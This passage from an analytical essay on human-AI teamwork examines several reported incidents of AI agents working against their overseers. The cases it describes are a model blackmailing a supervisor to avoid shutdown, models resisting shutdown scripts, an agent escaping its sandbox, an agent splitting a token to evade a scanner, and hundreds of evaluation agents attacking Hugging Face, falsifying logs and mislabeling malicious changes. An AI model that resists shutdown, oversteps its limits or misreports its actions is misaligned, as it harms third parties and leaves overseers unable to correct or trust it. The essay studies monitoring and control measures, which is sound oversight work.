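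A clearer instruction may do much less if the competing goal comes from training. A reader of the DeepMind post suggested replacing the math task with a goal instilled by fine-tuning, and one of the researchers replied that they would expect stronger resistance. That experiment would be closer to a machine with divergent objectives. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task, that continuing it would have caused no significant harm, and that one model accounted for most of the noncompliance after the instruction to comply. These are good reasons not to use the percentages as forecasts for other machines.

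### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gave models more than one way to respond to a shutdown they might object to. In the scenario Thorstad describes, Claude 4 had access to fictional company emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

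The researchers also tested whether models would resort to blackmail without a conflict of goals. They gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement system would share their goals. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage from the study that a reader quoted in reply to Rajamanoharan and Nanda. In their reasoning, some models dismissed the assurance because nobody could verify it. Others cited rules that did not exist, such as an ethical framework that permits self-preservation. Anthropic suspected that the cause was a combination of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

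This result is harder to attribute to ambiguous instructions than Palisade's, since the models had no assigned task that the shutdown would interrupt. But the setting was very artificial. The emails supplied a deadline, a victim and a secret to use against him, and a model may have taken the story as a cue to use all three. The test shows that models of 2025 could respond to a threatened shutdown with coercion, but not how often one would do so in an ordinary office.

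The model hid the blackmail from the company but not from the supervisor, who learned that it objected and what it wanted. In a narrow sense, it met both the duty to signal that it was unwilling and the duty to convey its goals. But challenge 7 requires the agent to convey its goals so that the *appropriate* team members can take part in the negotiation, and the model revealed its objection to the one person with a strong reason to keep it secret. An open objection, such as a message asking the supervisor and his colleagues to reconsider, would have let someone weigh the model's case without a threat. The requirement to reveal goals therefore needs to include limits on what a machine may do to achieve them.

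No one seems to have published a repeat of either the shutdown test or the blackmail test on the leading models of 2026. The closest recent evidence is about whether models stay within the limits of a task, and some of it comes from real use.

### The pull request on public GitHub

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described problems with a model the company had built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI employees were using the model internally, under monitoring. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement.

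OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked participants to submit them as a pull request, a proposed code change, on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access, so it spent an hour finding a vulnerability, got out and opened the pull request. Earlier models had also run into the sandbox's restrictions but had given up on that part of the task.

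As in Palisade's tests, the model had two instructions and could not follow both. A new employee might also have wondered whether the contest's rules or the manager's took precedence, and would probably have asked. Goal negotiation requires asking, which would have taken very little effort here.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped keep them aligned. The model may therefore have forgotten the Slack rule, which would be an erosion of common ground. Forgetting would explain only part of the behavior, because the sandbox was still a reminder that the model was not supposed to reach the outside world. Even a model that had forgotten the rule would have had to treat the sandbox as a barrier to defeat.

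In another incident, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to a problem, and it tried to get them from the evaluation's server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works as a key. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and had its program rejoin them when it ran, so the complete token never appeared in one place.

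The model stated, both in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, that it did this to get around the scanner. That met Challenge 5, the requirement to reveal status and intentions. But the model did not wait for an answer, so its openness would have protected the user only if someone had read the comments in time to intervene.

OpenAI suspended access to the model, then restored it on a limited basis after retraining it and adding a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to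 kill. That rating seems generous, since the command did no damage only because it timed out.

The user's decision to continue is a weak point if the machine's objectives diverge, just as human approval was a weak point in the permission checks on other agents. A user who has waited two days for a result would also want the pause to be a false alarm.

### GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its September release and found that it often exceeded its assigned scope. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in none of a smaller set of tests.

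In some runs, the model attacked targets after the testers had told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. Its reasoning sometimes described an action as out of scope and then justified it anyway, for example on the grounds that nothing explicitly forbade it, even though the testers' rule already forbade anything unlisted.

Ambiguous wording is a poor explanation for the runs in which the model recognized the limit. The Institute also cautioned that it ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and that some of the behavior may have depended on the model detecting that the environment was simulated.

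OpenAI reports the opposite trend in its own tests, where Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior. Both findings could be correct, because the model probably had less to gain by overstepping its limits in the coding tasks than in the Institute's cybersecurity scenarios. If so, an operator who assigns the model a task with a tempting shortcut should give more weight to the Institute's results than to an average over routine work.

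OpenAI then shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. It announced in late September that the model had not met its standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done. The model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose its actions.

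Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could carry on with a task without asking permission and sometimes turned to external tools or services when this could be unsafe. It had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

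In the GitHub case, the sandbox was an obstacle to the pull request, much as a broken software library or a confusing error message would have been. If training rewards a model for getting past whatever is in its way, the model has to learn separately that some obstacles are limits people set on purpose. The earlier models that gave up at the sandbox may have been less persistent rather than more respectful of the limit, so their good behavior was weak evidence of how later models would behave.

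The findings on scope and deception are worse together than separately. An operator can correct a model that exceeds its authorization if it reports this honestly, and can mostly tolerate a model that misreports its actions but stays within its scope. If a model exceeds its scope and also misreports its actions, the operator needs a record that the model did not write, such as a log of the network connections it opened.

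### Stops that cut access

In the Palisade and DeepMind tests, a script carried out the shutdown, but the model had access to the script, so the enforcement was not really external. When Gemini failed to comply, it sometimes tried to rename the script or remove its permission to run. This resistance would have mattered much less if someone had cut the power from another room.

| Way of stopping the machine | What it requires of the machine |
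|---|---|
| An instruction to stop | That it reads, understands and obeys the instruction |
| A shutdown script that the machine can edit | That it leaves the script alone |
| A separate monitor that pauses the session | Nothing, if the machine can neither reach nor mislead the monitor |
| Revoked logins, a blocked network or a power cut | Nothing, if these cover every route the machine can use |

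OpenAI used stops of the last kind repeatedly in 2026. It suspended access to the long-running model. Fortune (2026) reports that it also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could make these decisions without a model's consent and without first establishing what the models were pursuing.

Such stops depend on how quickly someone notices the problem and acts. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline exploited a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. A fast agent can do a great deal in that time. A monitor allowed to pause the run by itself would have prevented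 most of the delay, but it would also raise more false alarms.

Cutting access also does not reverse what the machine has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request on GitHub, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries, and a series of later records cited it. The leak was harmless enough in a public contest, but it would have been more serious if the model had posted customer data or a working cyberattack.

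The stop also has to cover everything the machine can use. If the fleet manager's assistant has a second login, or has already asked another program to make bookings, revoking the first login stops only part of the work. In one of the replayed sessions, OpenAI's model connected to other computers under its user's account, and tried unsuccessfully to connect to some belonging to other employees, without a good reason. After shutting down the original computer, an operator would have had to check the others too.

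The stop command is still worth having because an obedient assistant can finish its current booking, warn the drivers and hand over a list of what remains, whereas revoking its login may leave a truck half booked and a driver waiting. The manager could give the command first and revoke the login a few minutes later, whether or not the assistant has complied. Compliance would be only weak evidence that the assistant shares her objectives, because a machine that expects resistance to fail has a reason to obey even if its objectives conflict with hers.

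## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation that was supposed to keep every agent isolated. Hugging Face locked them out before OpenAI knew the agents were its own.

Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI wrote the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote the other account (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it. In this account, an agent "believed" something if its written reasoning stated it.

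### An evaluation with impossible tasks

The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. Each agent is one running copy of a model with its own sandbox. It gets a target program with a specified vulnerability and must exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI runs the test without some of its usual safeguards to find out the most a model can do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

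Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

On July 8, agents that were stuck began leaving notes for one another on a shared server that supplied their software packages. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the target. They didn't think they could use these flags, because they believed a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check. OpenAI had not set one up, and an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag.

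The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Others soon shared the method, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. By July 13, according to OpenAI, agents had run their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and had copied four private code repositories.

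### A passing score as a divergent objective

OpenAI wanted to measure its models' abilities accurately. The agents' behavior was aimed at a passing score, which would have hidden that they could not do the task. Their objective therefore diverged from OpenAI's, but this did not require hostility toward OpenAI or Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

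Some agents showed restraint. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. A third avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but continued the rest of the attack. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that the agents reasoned about how to avoid detection by people. But the agents' lack of hostility did not make them honest, since some gave malicious changes harmless-looking descriptions.

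The agents' misunderstanding of the scorer was probably only part of the problem. If someone had corrected them, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face, but they might well still have submitted the flags they had already worked out. OpenAI would then have credited its model with an ability it lacked. The instructions had also said that only the specified vulnerability counted, and agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged the limit and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

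OpenAI's later experiments provide better evidence for the misunderstanding view. In preliminary tests, a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. Those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds. This suggests that the agents' objective was not fixed, but such instructions still depend on the model's cooperation.

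The two reports disagree about what the agents hoped to find. OpenAI says they tried to cheat by looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. They had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. Still, Wijk and colleagues' explanation is more convincing than OpenAI's, because many agents were already confident that their task was impossible and so had little reason to look for a solution.

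Better protection for the answers would help prevent attacks by an agent looking for solutions. It would do less to stop an agent trying to find out how it will be graded, because that agent has a reason to target anything connected with the evaluation.

Neither motive explains why some agents ran experiments that gave the group information but risked ruining their own chance of passing. OpenAI believes that this collaboration grew out of training with an official tool for working with other agents, and it found that training had sometimes rewarded the use of unofficial channels too. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate causes in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants a full investigation to include them.

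Other questions remain open, partly because OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events between June 26 and July 13. The investigators also could not question the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. They did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing.

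| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw or learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Its report describes no response |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
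| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server | It took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | It asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| July 19 | A security alert pointed to unusual activity on its own systems | It began stopping ExploitGym runs |
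| July 20 | It found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | It contacted Hugging Face and discovered the connection |

At the time, overseers could see alarms, an outage and an unauthorized account. They learned what the agents had been planning, and why, only when they read the agents' messages and reasoning afterwards. OpenAI had monitored written reasoning mainly in its internal coding work. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

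Nobody could have predicted the exact attack from the agents' earlier behavior, but it was reasonable to expect that stuck agents would again look for a way out and ask one another for help. Agents had been leaving notes for one another since May, and on May 13 one of them had used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file. In a later review, OpenAI found that unauthorized probing of infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

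In early July, responders treated the compromised server as a security fault and closed the vulnerability. This did not change what the agents would do with an impossible task, and a day after the evaluations resumed, agents had found another way to leave notes. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that the message board existed or how significant it was. On-call staff had traced it more than a week earlier, so common ground had also broken down among the people.

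Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes more mildly that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Who stopped it

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. IT Brief Australia reports that the company's security system, which uses language models to pick out important signals, flagged the intrusion. It also reports that AI agents then helped reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. On July 13, Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, describes an intrusion driven from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent system. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company had not determined which model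 was behind it.

Hugging Face's security logs provided an independent measurement, and revoking the credentials served as external enforcement. Both worked without anyone knowing the agents' objectives or who was running them.

The attack had already lost much of its force when Hugging Face stopped it. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. It is therefore unclear how much further the attack would have gone if those agents had kept running.

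OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

More work remained after the evaluation was stopped. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that they had shut down every job using the research model's family, but they later found another version and shut it down on July 29. Other agents can also use what an agent leaves behind after its run ends. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had stored on the package server and used it to regain administrator access.

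### No agent told a person

The Basic Compact requires a partner to signal when it stops doing its part. No agent is known to have done this. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning, and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, none of which did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to do it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user."

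At least one agent recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part in the attack. It did not tell any person, so its refusal gave OpenAI no warning.

Some agents saw no way to report, so one easy improvement would be to give every agent a place to say that its task is impossible or that something has gone wrong. This would probably have helped in only a few cases, because most agents never considered reporting, and an agent that expects to lose a passing score by reporting has a reason to stay silent.

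### Good teammates on the wrong team

Toward one another, the agents met several of the requirements that they failed to meet toward OpenAI.

| Challenge | Among the agents | Toward OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Basic Compact) | Often kept promises to run risky experiments for the group | Left the assigned task without saying so |
| 4 (directability) | Took assignments and often obeyed a "hold" or "veto" | Crossed limits that they had recognized |
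| 5 (revealing status and intentions) | Posted results and apologized for false alarms | Wrote revealing reasoning, but sent no report |
| 7 (goal negotiation) | Asked for consent before contacting an outsider | Did not ask what to do about an impossible task |
| 9 (attention management) | Marked urgent messages and set up mailboxes | Raised no alert |

In one case, the agents coordinated about as well as people who had trained together would have. A shared file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was not responding. A teammate had a copy, but the group had agreed that only the responsible agent should write the file. The teammate checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the responsible agent returned, it thanked the teammate and resumed monitoring.

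The agents did not always coordinate well. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. In the period the investigators studied, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents for most of their analysis, and they warn that those AI agents may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated.

It is still reasonable to train agents for teamwork. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents so that it could divide up large jobs. But the ten challenges describe how to be a good partner without specifying to whom. An agent trained to meet them may become a better partner to whoever it is working with, and on the message board that was other agents with the same problem.

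By July 13, the agents could no longer trust that a message came from its stated sender, because one agent had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 posted the keys that others needed to verify the signatures. Yet at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

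### What observation costs without good faith

The agents used a great deal of shorthand, which is one way for a team to reduce the effort of coordination (challenge 10). Their messages were strings of abbreviations that other agents seemed to understand immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The investigators needed extensive context to interpret these messages, so the shorthand also made more work for anyone trying to oversee the agents.

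The record was also far too long for a few people to read. The agents had split their files into fragments, so the messages and files took up about 1.2 million entries. Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, about $300 per transcript. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and examining 20,000 of them at that rate would cost about $6 million. Routine monitoring should be cheaper because it doesn't have to reconstruct a whole incident.

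The investigators could not assume the agents were honest, so they could not rely on a short summary from each one and had to check whether the record was complete. An early set of about 285 transcripts contained only around 30% of the relevant agent activity. To test the later, larger set, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agents behind them, and they identified 99.

The investigators also could not assume the transcripts were accurate, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them. The known cases were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, so either the two reports refer to different logs or they disagree.

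Finally, the investigators had to watch their own AI analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysts made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One described how an agent had submitted a malicious change under a harmless label, but did not clearly call this deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first may have made the behavior sound too worrying, partly because the other agents had approved it. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but were not confident they would have detected any.

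Most of this effort went into working out what the agents had done and why. Detecting that something was wrong could have taken much less. Isolated agents should exchange no messages, so the message board that responders found on June 27 was reason enough to stop the run, even if nobody yet understood the messages. A team that doubts its partner's good faith can limit the work of monitoring by acting on simple violations like this one before it can explain them, although it will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

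### What OpenAI changed

By August 26, OpenAI had begun to restrict network access throughout its research systems. High-risk code now has to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one failure should not let an agent out. These limits do not depend on the agents' cooperation. The July limits did not depend on it either, and they failed because the agents found vulnerabilities in a service OpenAI had allowed them to use.

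OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of written reasoning to training runs and evaluations. The July agents would have been fairly easy to monitor this way because, although they tried to falsify records of their actions, they made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning. A model with more control over its reasoning might be harder to catch.

The training changes include rewarding honesty about failures, discouraging agents from exploiting graders, and setting thresholds for when staff must intervene in a run. Many of these changes were still in progress in August, and OpenAI had not yet shown how well they worked.

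Under the new procedure, staff also need a reason to let activity continue after a severe alert. In June, on-call staff let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning action. If the teams that receive a severe alert cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

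The agent that reached a public chatbot on September 20 provided an early test of these plans. The alert came well within the target, but OpenAI was much slower to stop the run.

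## Proposals for working with a machine whose good faith is not assumed

*The Dynamics of Trust in Cyberdomains* (Hoffman, Lee and colleagues, 2009) examines how a worker should calibrate trust in technology that is "potentially compromised". Hoffman and his co-authors Woods and Bradshaw had also helped write the ten challenges five years earlier. The paper is about computer networks under attack, so the bad faith comes from a hacker, but one of its observations applies equally to a machine with divergent objectives. A clever adversary keeps the network running well in order to manipulate its data unnoticed, so smooth operation is weak evidence that the network is sound.

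Hoffman and his co-authors treat trust as several relations that change with events. They list seven and describe how each applies to a person and to automation.

| Relation | Toward a person | Toward a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional trust | Takes what the person asserts as true | Takes what the machine does as correct, and is confident of being able to direct it |
| Contingent trust | Takes assertions as true in some circumstances | Takes actions as correct in some circumstances |
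| Antitrust | Takes all assertions as false and potentially misleading | Expects some actions to be wrong |
| Swift antitrust | Takes assertions as false because events have revealed the person's real intentions | Takes any action as possibly wrong |

In the last row, the person is distrusted because of a motive and the machine because of possible errors. The authors evidently saw that this was not enough, because another column says that someone in a state of swift antitrust is certain the technology "will provide misleading information". They don't explain what would make a machine mislead. In their much milder example of ordinary antitrust, researchers asked expert weather forecasters whether they trusted their technology. Many immediately answered "Never!", by which they meant that it would fail and they would need a workaround.

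Hoffman and colleagues recommend showing users what the automation does, why it does it and what its designer intended. They argue that people who cannot see what governs a machine's activity will develop both unjustified trust and unjustified mistrust. This is good advice when a machine is badly explained, but a compromised machine can give a false explanation.

The essay also notes that people can sometimes observe how automation performs only while they are relying on it, so an operator who stops using a machine out of suspicion may never learn whether the suspicion was right. The authors suggest that police could damage a criminal network by planting mistrust at a weak link. An attacker could presumably plant mistrust between a crew and an honest machine in the same way.

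### Probing a machine that can recognize a probe

In *Trust in Automation*, Hoffman, Johnson and colleagues (2013) proposed "active exploration for trusting", in which the operator probes the machine to test hypotheses about it instead of waiting to see how it performs. The fleet manager could give her assistant last year's records for a truck whose wheel bearing later failed, and see whether it points out the vibration reading. If the assistant is simply bad at bearings, a few records like this will reveal it, while months of ordinary use might not.

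The method works less well if the assistant can tell a probe from a real request. Suppose it buries the warning in 30% of the cases it takes to be real and never in a case it recognizes as a probe. If it recognizes a share r of the probes, the chance that n probes find nothing is

(1 − 0.3 × (1 − r))ⁿ

Suppose also that the manager initially thinks she is equally likely to have this assistant or an honest one that never buries a warning.

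| Share of probes recognized | Chance that 20 probes find nothing | Her estimate, after 20 clean probes, that the assistant buries warnings | Clean probes needed to lower the estimate to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 9 |
| 90% | 54% | 35% | 97 |
| 99% | 94% | 48% | About 980 |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | No number is enough |

Probing still works at 90%, but it takes about ten times as many probes. The manager's larger problem is that she doesn't know r, so she cannot tell which row applies to her.

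Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, had models sort transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92. The leading models of 2026 are much more capable, and GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test far more often than its predecessor's did.

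*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to take fewer covert actions, and their rate fell sharply. But awareness of being evaluated also reduced covert behavior, and unawareness increased it, so the researchers could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement. Recognition can also distort results in the other direction, as the UK's AI Security Institute cautioned about Astra's simulated attacks.

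The operator can make probes harder to recognize, for example by using real records and mixing them into the day's work. A machine that cannot tell probes from real cases also has to behave well in the real cases to be sure of passing the tests. A more robust option is to choose what to check after the machine has answered, as with random inspections of the trucks it recommends, because the requests then contain no sign of a test. But the manager can then check only situations that arise, whereas active exploration was meant to let her try the rare and dangerous ones. The check also comes after the recommendation, which may be too late if the machine can act on it without her.

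### Trust in what a machine is for

Probing tests what a machine does, but the theory of trust in automation also covers what the machine is for. The standard statement of this theory is *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by John Lee, a co-author of the 2009 essay, and Katrina See. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Three types of information support this attitude. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers developed it and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

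A divergent objective would show up in the machine's purpose. Lee and See match purpose with benevolence in trust between people, and trace it to work from 1953 on whether a speaker has a motive to lie. They hold that automation "lacks intentionality" and so can be neither loyal nor disloyal. They therefore adapt the idea by treating a machine as embodying its designers' intentions, so that an operator who knows what the designers wanted knows the machine's purpose.

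Telling operators what the designers intended was a sensible solution for an autopilot with fixed rules. It fails, and may even do harm, for a system that learned an objective its designers did not want, because an accurate account of their intentions would describe the wrong objective. Lee and See cite a study in which operators who read a description of the automation's purpose trusted it highly from the start. They also report that trust based on an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based only on its reliability. If the description is wrong, the operator could therefore keep trusting the system despite evidence that it should not be trusted.

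Lee and See's well-known advice is to calibrate trust to the machine's capability, which they draw as a diagonal line on a graph. Trust above the line leads to misuse, and trust below it leads people to reject useful help. The horizontal axis is labeled as capability, with "trustworthiness" in brackets. The two are nearly the same for a machine that can fail only through lack of ability. If objectives may diverge, though, a highly capable machine could deserve very little trust.

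Critics of the theory can overlook parts of it that help when a machine's good faith is in doubt. Lee and See want trust to be specific, so that an operator can trust one function and doubt another. The fleet manager could accept the assistant's transcription of sensor readings, which she can check against the log, without trusting its recommendations. Lee and See also expect people to make inferences from one type of information to another, and to lose trust when the inferences conflict. An assistant supposedly built for safety that keeps putting dangerous readings last would create such a conflict, if she noticed it.

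Later work in this tradition shifts from informing the operator to examining the relationship between operator and machine. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee argue that more information will not be enough for people and AI systems to work together in complex settings. They want machines to have responsivity, the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. Their team began with 15 items, drawn from problems known to affect trust, and grouped them into five working criteria: ability, human-centeredness, collaboration, contextualization and prioritization.

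Prioritization is closer to a requirement about intent than anything in the ten challenges. The machine should distinguish shared goals, such as the commander's, from the goals of the person it is working with, and put the shared goals first when the two conflict. If appropriate, it can also state how uncertain it is that it is aligned with the shared goals.

A machine unsure whether it has understood an order could use this last provision to prevent a serious mistake. The provision is a weaker safeguard against divergent objectives, because the machine is reporting on the very thing in doubt and could claim high confidence if it had something to hide. The rule about shared goals has a weakness too. An assistant scored on trucks in service could tell the fleet manager that the company needs its trucks on the road, presenting its own objective as the shared one that outranks her caution.

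Chiou and Lee call the criteria preliminary and plan to test them with people. Lee's (2025) slides on measuring responsivity, *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, include a focus on shared over individual goals among the qualities to be measured "perceptually", that is, by how the machine seems to people. One difficulty with this is that a machine could score well on such a scale while working against the people who rate it. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, most of the people whom a chatbot steered toward a harmful financial choice called it helpful. Chiou and Lee would answer that perceptions matter because they affect whether people stay engaged, and that complete control is unattainable in open environments anyway. Both points are reasonable, but they don't help an operator determine whether the machine's goals are the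 ones it appears to have.

### Whether to call the machine a teammate

Some researchers think the word "teammate" is itself a problem. Groom and Nass (2007), in *Can robots be teammates?*, compared robots with the requirements for a successful team member identified in research on human teams. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them from the team. They proposed judging a robot by how well it complements people. Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered AI* (2022), prefers to speak of "supertools" and remotely operated devices under human control. He thinks calling a computer a partner misleads designers and obscures the responsibility of the people who build and run it.

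Neither writer was addressing machines with hidden aims, but their advice is relevant to such machines. An operator who thinks of a machine as a teammate may assume it has accepted the Basic Compact, as colleagues do, whereas nobody expects a tool to keep an agreement. Shneiderman also wants audit trails, modeled on aircraft flight recorders, and independent oversight of the organizations that deploy AI. These can provide independent measurement if the system cannot edit the record.

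The word seems to influence people's attachment to machines, or at least to accompany it. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) repeats a 2009 news report about soldiers who worked with bomb-disposal robots. One soldier ran about 50 meters through machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot, and another wept as he asked a repair shop to fix "Scooby-Doo". The soldiers grew attached even though the robots were fairly simple and no one had programmed them to seek affection.

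Wood nevertheless argues against the tool view. An opaque system that adapts to its surroundings may do something its user did not expect or want, and Wood considers it risky, if not negligent, to think of such a system as one would a hammer. A hammer's user doesn't have to consider what it will do unsupervised. The critics of "teammate" have less to offer on this point, because calling a system with divergent objectives a "supertool" would not make it any less dangerous.

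Both sides want a human to remain responsible, and they disagree mainly about how the description of a machine affects the people who use it. Shneiderman expects people to defer too much to a machine described as a teammate, while Wood expects them to be careless with one described as a tool. Either could be right about particular operators. An experiment could settle much of the disagreement by giving two groups the same flawed system, described as a teammate to one and a tool to the other, and comparing how often each group checks the system's work.

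### Humans as handlers

In July 2026, Wood proposed that people should think of themselves as handlers of AI systems, in the way that a soldier handles a combat assault dog. The paper concentrates on the military because decisions there are fast and can kill. Wood rejects some writers' comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers, because children are too unpredictable and using them as soldiers is abhorrent. Others speak of centaurs, half human and half machine, but Wood thinks this hides the machine's ability to act independently, even against human intent.

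A dog is opaque, trainable, reliable most of the time and capable of disobeying. Its handler needs to be familiar enough with the dog to sense when it is likely to misbehave, but does not need to know how its brain works. Wood draws several practical consequences from this.

- Handlers should take part in the system's training, see the mistakes it makes and actively try to trick or "break" it.
- In the field, they decide whether conditions are safe enough to use the system at all, and must halt a strike if they are not.
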